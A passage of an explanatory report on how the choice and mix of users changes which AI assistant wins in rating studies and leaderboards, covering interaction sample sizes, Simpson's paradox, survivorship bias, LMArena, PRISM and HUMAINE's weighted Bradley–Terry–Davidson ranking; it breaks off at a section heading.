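Neither type's preference is significant on its own, even under the more favourable assumption. For the Rationals, the 95 percent confidence interval runs at best from about −0.3 to 1.8 points, so they may have no preference. The interaction is significant if ratings are uncorrelated between tasks, but a correlation above about 0.26 would raise its p-value above 0.05. Such a correlation is plausible, since some people rate more generously than others.

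The test for an interaction also has to account for how the personality types were chosen. Yunusov and colleagues highlighted the pair with the most opposed preferences out of the six possible pairs of four types. Testing all four types together accounts for this selection and gives a p-value of at least 0.08. The study therefore gives reason to look for a crossover between personality types, but does not establish one.

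Yunusov and colleagues also found that Rationals wrote more positive comments about GPT-4 and Idealists about Claude. These comments only weakly confirm the ratings, because they came from the same 32 people about the same sessions. If the four Rationals who used GPT-4 happened to be easy to please, both their ratings and their comments would be more positive.

Task success would have been more independent evidence. The loan questions had definite answers, and the researchers noted that students who answered correctly tended to write shorter prompts (122 words on average, compared with 322 for the other students). But the researchers did not report success by personality type or model, so readers can't tell whether Rationals liked GPT-4 because it helped them find the right number or for some other reason.

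### How many people an interaction takes

A study large enough to compare two assistants overall may be far too small to show that the comparison differs between groups. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, derives the difference. Suppose N people are divided equally among two groups and two assistants, and ratings within each cell have a standard deviation of σ. The overall difference compares two averages of N/2 people, so its standard error is

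√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four averages of N/4 people, so its standard error is twice as large:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

Estimating an interaction takes four times as many people as estimating an overall difference of the same size, and 16 times as many if the interaction is half as large.

For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. To detect an interaction of 0.5 standard deviations, a study needs (2.8 × 4 / 0.5)², or about 500 people. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 3,100.

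The comparison needs fewer people if each person uses both assistants. If r is the correlation between people's ratings of the two assistants, the required number falls to (1 − r)/2 of the original. The table shows the result for r = 0.5.

| True interaction | One assistant each | Both assistants each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 500 people | 125 people |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 3,100 people | 780 people |

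Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour for sessions averaging 52 minutes. At that rate, paying 3,100 people for one session each would cost about £32,000 before recruitment fees, and paying 780 people would cost about £8,000.

Comparing success rates also requires large samples. A yes-or-no outcome with a success rate near 50 percent has a standard deviation of about 0.5. If A's lead over B is ten percentage points larger in one group than in the other, the interaction is 0.2 standard deviations, and a study with one attempt per person needs 3,100 people to detect it.

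The comparison of Rationals with Idealists involved 16 people, so the standard error of the interaction was 4σ/√16 = σ, or one standard deviation. The true interaction had to be at least 2.8 standard deviations for the comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Significant results from such small studies tend to be exaggerated, because only unusually large estimates reach significance. In Gelman's example of a study with a 10 percent chance of detecting an interaction, the significant estimates average more than three times the true value.

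This makes the original result a poor guide to how many people a replication needs. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, warn against planning a study around the estimate from a small pilot. The observed effect of 1.5 points is between about 1.5 and 2.8 standard deviations, depending on the unknown correlation between tasks. A researcher who assumed a true effect of 2 standard deviations would recruit about 31 people, but the study would need about 500 if the true effect were a quarter of that.

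Some researchers never test the interaction. Instead, they conclude that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other, a common mistake that the research methods blog Data Colada describes. If assistant A leads assistant B by 0.6 points among younger users (p = 0.04) and by 0.5 points among older users (p = 0.08), the groups hardly differ. The evaluator has to test the 0.1-point difference between the two leads.

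### Looking for a replication

No replication of the Keirsey study has turned up. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed research on how users' personalities relate to their views of language-model tools in *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants*. They found twelve studies, all using the Big Five, and their summary lists none that compares one assistant with another. The twelve do not include the Keirsey study itself, so the review may also have missed or excluded a replication.

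The findings in the review are inconsistent. More extraverted people found AI tools easier to use in two studies, but less useful in another. One study found that the effects of the Big Five largely disappeared after adjustment for other factors. Wittig and colleagues also surveyed 29 software developers, then surveyed 11 of them again a year later. More agreeable developers reported worse experiences with AI tools at work in the first survey and better ones in the second. Chance could easily produce such a reversal with so few people and no correction for the number of tests. Even a consistent link between personality and ratings would not show that people with different personalities prefer different assistants, because extraverts might rate every assistant higher.

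A replication should name the two types and the expected direction in advance, let each person use both models without knowing which is which, and report task success along with the ratings. Yunusov and colleagues do not say whether they assigned models at random, so the replication should randomise the order and say so. It should also publish each person's anonymised ratings. If the original study had done this, much of the reconstruction above would have been unnecessary.

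Choosing the models is harder because GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 are obsolete, and there is no reason to expect today's ChatGPT and Claude to appeal to the same types as their predecessors. A hypothesis about a feature of the answers would stay relevant longer. In their comments, Rationals wrote about precision and completed requests, and an Idealist complained that chatbots poorly grasp how the human mind works. A study could give the same current model two sets of instructions and test whether analytical people gain more from precise, compact answers. A positive result would help predict which assistants suit which people after the models change.

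Simulated users can't replace real ones in these comparisons. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants and repeat the experiment. The simulated users produced roughly the same overall ranking of models but predicted individual preferences poorly. They also resembled each other much more than the real participants did. A newer simulator might do better, but this one failed to capture the differences between people that make up a crossover.

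### What a small qualitative study can show

An evaluator who can't afford hundreds of participants can still find out what a larger study should measure. In *Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants*, Egede, Al Haque and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT with ChatBlackGPT, an assistant that Black technologists designed for Black users. They asked both assistants 271 questions about Black culture and the African diaspora and automatically measured the sentiment and reading level of the answers. Three of the researchers also closely read the answers to four questions and noted differences in content and style.

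The automatic measure of sentiment showed little difference between ChatGPT and ChatBlackGPT, since both answered in a neutral or positive tone, but the close reading showed more. One question came from a Black woman planning a trip to the southern United States to learn about the civil rights movement. ChatGPT told her to read local authors, while ChatBlackGPT recommended two books by name. ChatGPT also advised her to "Acknowledge Your Privilege", although she had said that she was Black. In general, ChatBlackGPT gave more historical background and more concrete resources, and it acknowledged the user's stated identity, which ChatGPT tended to avoid.

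These observations suggest asking whether an answer names a usable resource and whether it takes account of what the user said about themselves, which a standard helpfulness rating would miss. Most of ChatBlackGPT's answers were at a college reading level, while most of ChatGPT's were at a high-school level, so ChatBlackGPT might serve some readers worse despite its richer answers.

No users took part in the study, so it can't show that ChatBlackGPT serves Black users better. Egede and colleagues are Black and Brown women and drew on their own experience, but they acknowledge that their college education also shaped their interpretation. They present the work as preliminary and plan a survey, interviews and workshops with Black adults, which could show whether Black users prefer ChatBlackGPT for such questions. To show that the preference depends on users' backgrounds, the researchers would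 also need other users to compare both assistants on the same questions, since people of any background might prefer an answer that names two good books.

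## How the choice of users can change the winner

Two comparisons of the same assistants can have different winners because different people took part. This can happen when there is a crossover, where one assistant is better for some user groups and another is better for others. The winner then depends on how many members of each group the evaluator recruits, and each result is correct for its own mix of users. The winner can also change when one assistant is better for everyone, if people rate only the assistant they already use. In that case, one of the results is wrong. The two problems need different remedies, so an evaluator has to find out which one is present.

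### When the mix of users decides

In the Keirsey study, Yunusov and colleagues reported that Rationals rated GPT-4 at 4.3 and Claude 3.5 at 3.7, while Idealists rated them at 3.6 and 4.4. Suppose a population contains only these two types, and r is the share of Rationals. GPT-4's average lead is then

0.6r − 0.8(1 − r) = 1.4r − 0.8

Claude and GPT-4 tie when the share of Rationals among users is 0.8/1.4, or about 57 percent. Claude wins by 0.24 points when the share is 40 percent, and GPT-4 wins by 0.18 when it is 70 percent. If every group favored the same assistant, the mix of users could change only the size of its lead.

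The 57 percent figure is only an illustration, because each of the four averages behind it comes from four people. The averages calculated earlier from the task ratings put each type's preference at 0.75 points, which moves the threshold to 50 percent. If the Rationals' true preference for GPT-4 were only 0.2 points, the threshold would be about 80 percent, and if they had no preference, Claude would win in every mix that included Idealists. The two models' near-tie in the full study may also result from recruitment, since Yunusov and colleagues chose equal numbers of each type.

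The mix of languages or tasks can also decide the winner. In the test by Moskvina and colleagues, Grok-3 beat GPT-4o by nine points in English but lost by five in Catalan. For an organisation whose users write in those two languages, GPT-4o would be the better choice on this test if fewer than about 36 percent (5/14) of the questions were in English.

### When each assistant has its own raters

In the next example, with invented numbers, assistant A is slightly better than B for both age groups, but more of B's users are young.

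| | Rating by young users | Rating by older users | Young share of its users | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 4.5 | 3.5 | 20% | 3.7 |
| Assistant B | 4.4 | 3.4 | 80% | 4.2 |

B's average is half a point higher, although A leads by 0.1 points in each group. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Young people rate both assistants one point higher than older people do, and B's share of young users is 60 percentage points larger. The difference in users therefore gives B an advantage of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points, which is larger than A's lead of 0.1 within each group. If both assistants had the same mix of users, A would lead by 0.1 points whatever the mix.

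An evaluator can tell the two problems apart by comparing the assistants within each group. If A leads in every group but trails overall, the difference between their user bases caused the reversal. If A leads in one group and B in another, there is a crossover, and the evaluator has to decide how much each group's experience should count before naming a single winner. Assigning assistants at random, or having everyone try both, gives each assistant a similar mix of raters. This doesn't resolve a crossover, because the overall winner still depends on the mix of people in the study.

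### How the user bases differ

The main assistants have different users. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants. Those who mainly used Claude were 33 years old on average, compared with 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini. Claude's users were also the most likely to be men, and the share earning over $100,000 was 20 percentage points higher than among Gemini's users. Claude's and ChatGPT's users did not differ clearly in income.

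A difference in income distorts a comparison only if people with different incomes give different ratings. If high earners rated every assistant half a point higher than other people, the 20-percentage-point difference in their share of users would give Claude an undeserved advantage of 0.1 points over Gemini. This advantage is small, but differences in age, gender and task could add to it. For example, Claude was the main assistant for only 7 percent of users but for 33 percent of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39 percent. Comparing ratings from each assistant's own users therefore partly means comparing programming with other work.

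Claude's users have a low average age, but most young people mainly use other assistants. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent of all users and led in every age group. Among people aged 18 to 24, Claude was also behind Gemini. A university choosing an assistant for its students would therefore learn little from the average age of Claude's users.

In Zou's results, how assistants rank on trust depends on who is asked. Among people who knew an assistant but did not use it, 60 percent ranked Gemini among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 54 percent for ChatGPT and 41 percent for Claude. Among each assistant's own users, ChatGPT (about 78 percent) and Claude (76 percent) were almost level. Among people who had used and ranked both ChatGPT and Claude, 59 percent placed Claude higher.

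The last comparison is the fairest, because the same people judged both assistants. But people who use both are not typical. Many probably started with the better-known ChatGPT and then sought out Claude, which suggests they already expected to like it. Zou acknowledges that the survey can't show whether using an assistant makes people trust it or people start using the one they already trust.

### A satisfaction survey of seven assistants

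In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, their satisfaction with each AI assistant they had used in the past six months. They recruited respondents in late 2025, mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and almost 80 percent used AI chat every day.

| Assistant | Raters | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 |
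| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 |
| Llama | 21 | 2.95 |

No difference between any two assistants was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Awan and colleagues suggest that the top three have converged in perceived quality, although they note that a five-point scale may hide differences. The small samples may also hide differences. The difference between Claude and ChatGPT has a margin of error of about 0.35 points, so one of them could still satisfy these users better by a third of a point.

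The results by occupation are weaker still, because only 14 developers and nine students rated Claude. Claude led ChatGPT by 0.34 points among developers and by 0.13 among students. Since Claude's overall lead was only 0.02, ChatGPT must have led among everyone else, by about 0.2 points. The apparent crossover between developers and these remaining respondents is an interaction of about 0.55 points, with a margin of error of about 0.8.

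People had also chosen the assistants they rated, so each average comes from a different group of users. The 100 people who had started with ChatGPT as their first AI chat tool rated it 4.16 on average, while the 39 who had tried another tool first rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that people's first assistant sets their expectations. If the two groups had been equally large, ChatGPT's average would have been 3.49, just below Gemini's. The 1.34-point difference between the groups is far larger than the 0.02 points between the top assistants, so the mix of users can change which assistant ranks first.

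More than 80 percent of respondents used at least two assistants and rated them with identical questions, so Awan and colleagues could have compared Claude and ChatGPT among only those who had rated both. Instead, they treated the ratings of each assistant as separate samples in their significance tests. The restricted comparison would have included at most 45 people, but it would have been better because it removed the differences between the two user bases.

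### When unhappy users leave

A survey of current users leaves out people who tried an assistant and gave it up. Suppose 100 people try an assistant, and 60 would rate it 4.5 and 40 would rate it 2.5, for an average of 3.7. If 30 of the unhappy users leave, the average among the remaining 70 is 4.2, although the assistant hasn't changed. This survivorship bias can favour the assistant that loses more of its unhappy users.

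How easily people can stop using an assistant also affects who is surveyed. Zou found that only 28 percent of paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot were personal purchases, compared with 79 percent for ChatGPT, and that employers and schools provided the rest. An employee who dislikes Copilot may have to keep using it and would still appear in a survey of its users, whereas an unhappy ChatGPT subscriber can cancel.

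In the satisfaction survey, people who had used ChatGPT longer were slightly more satisfied with it (a rank correlation of 0.18). Awan and colleagues interpret this as a sign of survivorship bias, but people may also get better at using an assistant with practice. More than half of ChatGPT's raters had used it for over 18 months, while more than half of DeepSeek's had used it for less than six months. The two assistants had the same average rating, but dissatisfied ChatGPT users had had much more time to leave before the survey. However, some of DeepSeek's users may still have been enjoying the novelty.

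An evaluator can reduce the bias by recruiting everyone who has ever tried an assistant and asking former users why they stopped. In a trial that assigns people an assistant, the evaluator should also collect a final rating from those who drop out.

### Who votes on public leaderboards

On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, visitors write a request and see answers from two anonymous models. They then vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". Because the site chooses the models and hides their names until after the vote, a model's fans can't seek it out. This largely solves the problem of different people rating each model, but the ranking still depends on who visits the site.

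Little is known about these visitors. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) criticises the site for lacking information about their demographics and education. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the public record of votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The record gives the language of each request but identifies voters only by a scrambled code based on their network address. The most active 1 percent of codes accounted for 22 percent of the 1.26 million votes they studied most closely. The number of voters is uncertain because people can share an address or use more than one.

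The site's ranking method also ignores differences between voters. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a single positive strength π and calculates the chance that model A beats model B as

π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

Suppose assistant A wins 60 percent of its votes against assistant B. This could happen because every voter prefers A's answers 60 percent of the time, or because 60 percent of voters always prefer A and the other 40 percent always prefer B. Both cases produce the same lead, about 70 points on the site's scale, but A is the better choice for everyone in the first case and the wrong choice for 40 percent of voters in the second. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models in which two populations with different preferences produce the same ranking.

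To distinguish these cases, an evaluator needs to know which votes came from the same group. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that groups within the LMArena data differ substantially in which of two models they prefer. But when two models are close, groups can easily appear to disagree by chance. If A's true chance of winning is 52 percent in both groups, and each group casts 100 votes, the groups will favour opposite models about 45 percent of the time. As with ratings, the evaluator has to test the difference between the groups directly.

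A ranking can also be checked against votes from other users. The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines 137,293 votes on French-language conversations there. The requests on the French site also differ, so a different ranking there would not prove that French people have different tastes. In 19 percent of the votes, users had picked the two models themselves, so those votes share the problem of self-chosen assistants.

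### Voters and standards change over time

Different people judged models on LMArena at different times, using different requests. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. The share in Russian alone grew from 1 percent to 15.7 percent by December 2024. A model unusually good at Russian would have gained from this change without improving, unless the site had already retired it.

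Voters' standards also changed. Chen and colleagues tracked pairs of unchanged model versions and found that the share of "both are bad" votes for a given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Returning voters showed the same trend, so new voters can't be the whole explanation. If an evaluator had collected ratings of assistant A in January and assistant B in August, B would probably have faced harsher judges.

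Comparative votes were more stable. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. This is reassuring for head-to-head comparisons, but it is an average over many pairs of models. Some groups could have moved toward the stronger model while others moved away, so the result doesn't show that all groups prefer the same model.

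### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows

Singh and colleagues criticise the site's "sampling", by which they mean how often it shows each model, not which people vote. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34 percent of comparisons, while no model from the smaller company Reka exceeded 3.3 percent. Showing a model more often makes its score more precise and gives its maker more data, but doesn't by itself raise the score.

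The study's clearest evidence of unfairness is that the site let some companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. A company can therefore gain by choosing the better of two scores, even when the versions are equally good.

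The evidence about voters is much weaker. Singh and colleagues write that the site's users lean towards developers, citing the topics of the requests. A sample of 33,000 requests included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer, which suggests a particular kind of visitor but doesn't establish anyone's occupation. Singh and colleagues also did not compare the rankings that different groups of voters would produce.

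The study included a simulation with four imaginary models and two kinds of task, in which requests shifted from one kind to the other halfway through. Removing one model at that point changed the final ranking. The simulation shows that a changing mix of requests can distort a ranking, but it doesn't show how much this has happened on the real site, because the researchers chose the models' win rates themselves.

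Companies can also train a model to suit the site's visitors. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of a small model's training data that came from the site from zero to 70 percent, its win rate against a fixed opponent on requests typical of the site rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Its score on a general-knowledge exam fell from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. An LLM judge decided the wins, so the size of the gain with human voters is uncertain. A high rank may partly reflect how well a company knows the site's visitors, which is of little use to a buyer whose users make different requests. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, which they disclose.

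### How sampling changed the choice in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* links ratings to the raters' backgrounds, which the public record of votes on LMArena does not. Its participants rated 21 models in late 2023. About 300 participants were from the United States and another 300 or so from Britain, in samples designed to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

The PRISM researchers used these samples to test what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 Americans at random and found the model with the highest average rating in that group. Then they checked how the whole American sample, and parts of it, had rated that model. They repeated this many times, and also drew groups of 100 that contained only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over.

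Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the whole sample rated lower. Groups of 100 men also tended to choose models that were worse for the whole sample than those chosen by mixed groups of 100. The whole sample rated the models chosen by groups of 100 white people at least as highly as the mixed groups' choices, but non-white people rated them lower. A choice can therefore look good on average while making a minority worse off. The British results were similar.

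The analysis may exaggerate the advantage of mixed groups because it counted some people's ratings twice. The ratings from women in a mixed group helped both to choose the model and to measure how well it served women, so a model that got a few high ratings from them by chance would gain at both stages. Groups of men had no such advantage, because their ratings weren't used to measure the effect on women. A cleaner test would choose the model with one half of the sample and judge it with the other. The researchers also point out that they can't tell whether the groups liked different answers or had different conversations.

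The most popular model in the American sample was people's first choice only 45 percent of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others. The researchers plausibly conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. But people's choices are partly random, so the figure does not mean that 55 percent of Americans had a different lasting favourite. When Kirk and colleagues invited some of the participants back for their experiment, those people's ratings and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on the favourite only 68.8 percent of the time.

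Rankings also differed by region. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, rose seven places among people from Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans. Some of these shifts are probably noise. In a random sample of 100 participants, each pair of models was compared only about 14 times, so a win rate near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 26 points.

Among 14 models that appear in both PRISM and Chatbot Arena, OpenAI's GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM, while some open-weight models, such as Zephyr 7B, ranked higher. The datasets differed in more than their users. PRISM participants were asked to have many conversations about values and controversial subjects, and the models were told to keep their answers to 50 words. Zephyr did well in the controversial conversations but not when people could talk about anything, so the topics probably explain part of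 its higher rank.

No repeat of the PRISM sampling experiment has been found, but Kirk and colleagues ran a related experiment. They trained one version of a Llama model on the pooled ratings of all PRISM participants and another that adapted to each person's own ratings. When participants compared the opening answers, they chose the adapted version 31.8 percent of the time, the pooled version 28.5 percent and the original model 22.0 percent. If tastes differed greatly, the adapted version should have won by more. Either people mostly like the same things in an answer, or about 45 ratings per person were too few to learn each person's tastes.

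## Ranking assistants for a stated population

If the winner depends on who takes part, a ranking should state which population it describes, such as all adults in a country or the students of one university. The evaluator then estimates how the assistants compare within each user group and weights each group by its share of that population. HUMAINE, a study and leaderboard run by the recruitment company Prolific, uses this method. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes a version in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models.

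### How HUMAINE collects judgements

Prolific recruited participants in 22 strata, which are groups with their own recruitment targets. Each country had three age bands (18 to 34, 35 to 54, and 55 and over) and four ethnic groups. The remaining strata were political, with three allegiances in the United States and five parties in Britain. The strata overlapped, so a Hispanic Democrat aged 25 could take part once for each of three strata. People could also return in later rounds of data collection to compare new pairs of models.

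Participants chose their own topic and talked to two anonymous models side by side, with each message going to both. After at least three messages, they picked a winner or declared a tie on five questions: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, trust and safety, and the overall winner.

The researchers sent the same messages to both models because separate conversations would soon have diverged, and people would have been comparing answers to different questions. The drawback is that every follow-up has to suit both responses. If one model asks a clarifying question and the other answers at once, the participant can't reply naturally to both.

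The five judgements are not fully independent. In a later analysis, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a single factor accounted for 65 percent of the variation in the five answers. Most people apparently formed one general impression that influenced all their answers, so a model's wins on all five questions are not five independent results.

An algorithm chose which models to compare, favouring pairs whose outcome was hardest to predict. Strong models were therefore mostly compared with other strong models, and their raw win rates would make them look worse than they are. Prolific needed a statistical model that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents.

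### The Bradley–Terry–Davidson model

The Bradley–Terry model behind LMArena's ranking gives each AI model a single strength. HUMAINE's version, the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, also covers ties, and Prolific added adjustments for the voter's demographic groups. It first calculates A's lead over B for a particular voter, written η:

η = (θ(A) − θ(B)) + α × (u(A) − u(B))

The baseline skill θ is a model's general appeal. The adjustment u is the sum of three terms, one each for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. If a model appeals more to young people than to others, its age term is positive for young voters. The constant α is 1/√3, which keeps the sum of the three terms on about the same scale as a single term.

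The lead then determines the probability of each outcome:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν, so that the three probabilities add up to 1. The tie parameter ν is larger for questions on which people often can't decide. Between two equally good models, the chance of a tie is ν/(2 + ν), or about 11 percent when ν is 0.25. With ν set to zero, the formulas reduce to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

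A win counts as one point and a tie as half a point, so model A's expected points against model B are P(A wins) + ½P(tie). A model's score on the leaderboard is the sum of its expected points against all the others. With 28 models, the maximum score is 27 and the average is 13.5.

Each of the five questions has its own tie parameter, which is the same for all voters. That is a simplification, because older people declare more ties. On task performance, people aged 18 to 34 declared a tie in 32 percent of comparisons, compared with 39 percent for those aged 55 and over.

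### Partial pooling

When a group has few votes, the estimate of its adjustment is unreliable. Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting that estimate and ignoring the group in favor of the overall average. It pulls each group's estimate toward the average, and pulls harder when the group has little data or when groups generally differ little.

HUMAINE estimates from the votes how much groups differ. Each demographic trait has a parameter τ, which Prolific's *HUMAINE*, the note that launched the leaderboard, calls a "volume control". If preferences vary strongly with age, τ for age becomes large, which allows large age adjustments. If preferences hardly vary with politics, the political adjustments shrink toward zero.

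A simplified formula shows the effect:

pooled estimate = raw estimate × τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the raw estimate. Suppose the votes of one group suggest an adjustment of 0.30, with a standard error of 0.15. If τ is 0.30, the pooled estimate is 0.24. If τ is 0.08, it is only 0.07. (The value 0.08 is roughly what HUMAINE assumes on average before it sees any votes.)

Partial pooling prevents many false alarms, but it can hide a real problem. Suppose three ethnic groups have the same preferences and one model serves a fourth, smaller group much worse. Because the other three groups are similar, the estimated variation between groups (τ) stays small, and the fourth group's estimate moves toward the average. An evaluator looking for unequal service should therefore report a small group's raw estimate along with the pooled one.

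### Reweighting to a population

The final step is post-stratification, which gives each group's adjustment the weight of that group in the population:

population skill = θ + α × (weighted average of age adjustments + weighted average of ethnicity adjustments + weighted average of political adjustments)

An invented example shows how the weights work. Age is the only trait, so α is 1. Assistant A leads B by 0.05 in baseline skill. The difference between their adjustments adds 0.30 to A's lead among young users, changes nothing among middle-aged users, and subtracts 0.30 among older users. A therefore leads by 0.35 among young users and by 0.05 among middle-aged users, but trails by 0.25 among older users.

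In a sample that is 60 percent young, 30 percent middle-aged and 10 percent older, A's average lead is

0.05 + (0.60 × 0.30) + (0.30 × 0) + (0.10 × −0.30) = 0.20

The table shows the same calculation for two populations, with expected points for a tie parameter of 0.25.

| | Young | Middle | Older | A's lead | A's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 60% | 30% | 10% | +0.20 | 0.59 |
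| Population 1 | 28% | 32% | 40% | +0.014 | 0.51 |
| Population 2 | 20% | 30% | 50% | −0.04 | 0.48 |

A looks clearly better in the sample, but the two assistants are nearly tied in population 1, and B is slightly better in population 2. B ranks higher whenever the share of older people exceeds the share of young people by more than about 17 percentage points (0.05/0.30).

A's lead over B in population 1 is too small to matter. A's expected score is 0.506 points, where 0.5 is a draw, and shrinking the margin of error to the size of that lead would take about 22,000 direct comparisons of A and B. HUMAINE collected about 24,000 comparisons across all its models.

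Reweighting also makes results less precise when the sample's makeup differs greatly from the population's. Suppose 1,000 people, in the same proportions as the sample, each compare A and B once, and the evaluator weights the raw results to match population 2. The 100 older people then account for half of the result, which is about as uncertain as a result from 350 people recruited in population 2's proportions. Prolific reduced this problem by recruiting similar numbers for each stratum.

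HUMAINE averages the skills first, then converts them into points. In the invented case the order makes almost no difference, but it can matter when groups disagree strongly. If A led by 3 among 40 percent of users and trailed by 1.5 among the rest, its average lead would be 0.3, which converts to 0.63 expected points. Yet if everyone voted, A would get only about 0.44 points per vote, because it can't win more than all of a group's votes, however large its lead there. When differences are that large, the evaluator should calculate the points within each group and then average them.

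The evaluator chooses the population. Prolific weights its results to census data, which include adults who never use AI. An organisation choosing an assistant for its own staff should use its staff's ages instead, and could do so with the published adjustments or votes, without a new study. Neither country's census records party allegiance, so the political weights must come from another source, which the paper doesn't name.

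### What HUMAINE found

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, and the statistical model gave it a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 assistants. DeepSeek V3 was second. Behind them, Mistral's Magistral Medium and two Grok models from xAI had closely overlapping scores.

The ranking varied most with age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher among older people than younger people, and came first among older people in both countries.

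Young Americans ranked Magistral Medium ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and older Americans did the reverse, which suggests that the two groups prefer different models. But two models can easily swap first and second place by chance, and the paper doesn't report how likely it is that Magistral was really ahead among the young. Prolific has published the votes, so an outsider could check this.

On trust and safety, 65 percent of judgements were ties, compared with 10 percent for the overall winner. Most conversations probably gave people nothing to judge, since someone who asks for a recipe seldom learns whether a model handles dangerous requests well. The ties could instead mean that the models were equally trustworthy. The researchers recommend separate tests with topics that raise questions of trust and safety.

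All these models have been superseded. The latest standings found are from July 2026 and cover 54 models. Bhatia (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* that three Google models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were at the top. OpenAI's three new GPT-5.6 models, Terra, Luna and Sol, entered 27th, 36th and 38th, behind the company's older GPT-5.2 Chat at 11th. In Prolific's June data, Gemini 2.5 Pro was fifth. The July standings predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

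### Why ranks look more dramatic than votes

A shift of 2.8 places is a poor measure of how much better or worse a group is served, because the size of the shift depends on how close together the models' scores are. Suppose ten models in the middle of the table are spaced 0.1 points apart on the 27-point scale. A model that gains 0.3 points rises three places, but its expected result against each opponent improves by only about 0.01 points.

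In the July standings, GPT-5.2 Chat was 16 places above Terra, but Terra would still win 43 percent of their contests, according to the fitted model. It would win 38 percent against Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had been second in June. An organisation that chose Terra for its price would therefore disappoint fewer of its users than the ranks suggest.

Ranks also shift by chance. The paper reports between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per stratum, so an average model appeared in roughly 130 to 190 of them. Without partial pooling, its win rate there would have a margin of error of seven to eight percentage points, enough to move it several ranks. The measure of rank shifts counts moves in either direction as positive, so it would be above zero even if every group had the same preferences.

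The paper doesn't estimate how large the shifts would be by chance. The smaller figures for ethnicity and politics are somewhat reassuring, since those groups are similar in size to the age groups and noise should affect them too. But the comparison is imperfect, because partial pooling suppresses noise more strongly for traits with a small τ. A direct test would be to repeatedly shuffle the age labels among participants and refit the model. Most of the 2.8-place shift would be real if the average shift with shuffled labels were about 1, but noise if it were 2.5.

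Magistral Medium's fall with age is more convincing than the average because it occurred in both countries, which had separate participants. It is less certain whether political or ethnic groups disagree more. The launch note, based on slightly fewer people and 27 models, reported more disagreement between ethnic groups than between political groups, but the paper reports the opposite.

Prolific's own launch note says demographic differences were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. Its later analysis reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1 percent of how people judge. Prolific reconciles this with the rank shifts by distinguishing individuals from groups. If a model beats the average opponent 51 percent of the time in one group and 49 percent in another, knowing a voter's group barely helps predict their vote. But over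 50 opponents, the difference adds up to one point of score, which can move the model several places in the ranking.

This explanation makes sense, but the 1 percent figure measures people's style of judging rather than which model they choose. Style here includes whether they favour one model on every question or make trade-offs, and how much they write in their comments. To measure differences in model choice, Prolific would have to report how much better it can predict votes when it knows the voters' groups.

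Rankings also shifted visibly by country, though the differences were small. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's main model ranked three to four places higher in the United States, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in Britain. Terra's average rank was 24th in the United States and 27th in Britain. Bhatia warns that about 1,100 comparisons are enough to place a new model in a tier but not at an exact rank, and that the group results have even wider error bars.

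### Combined groups and missing traits

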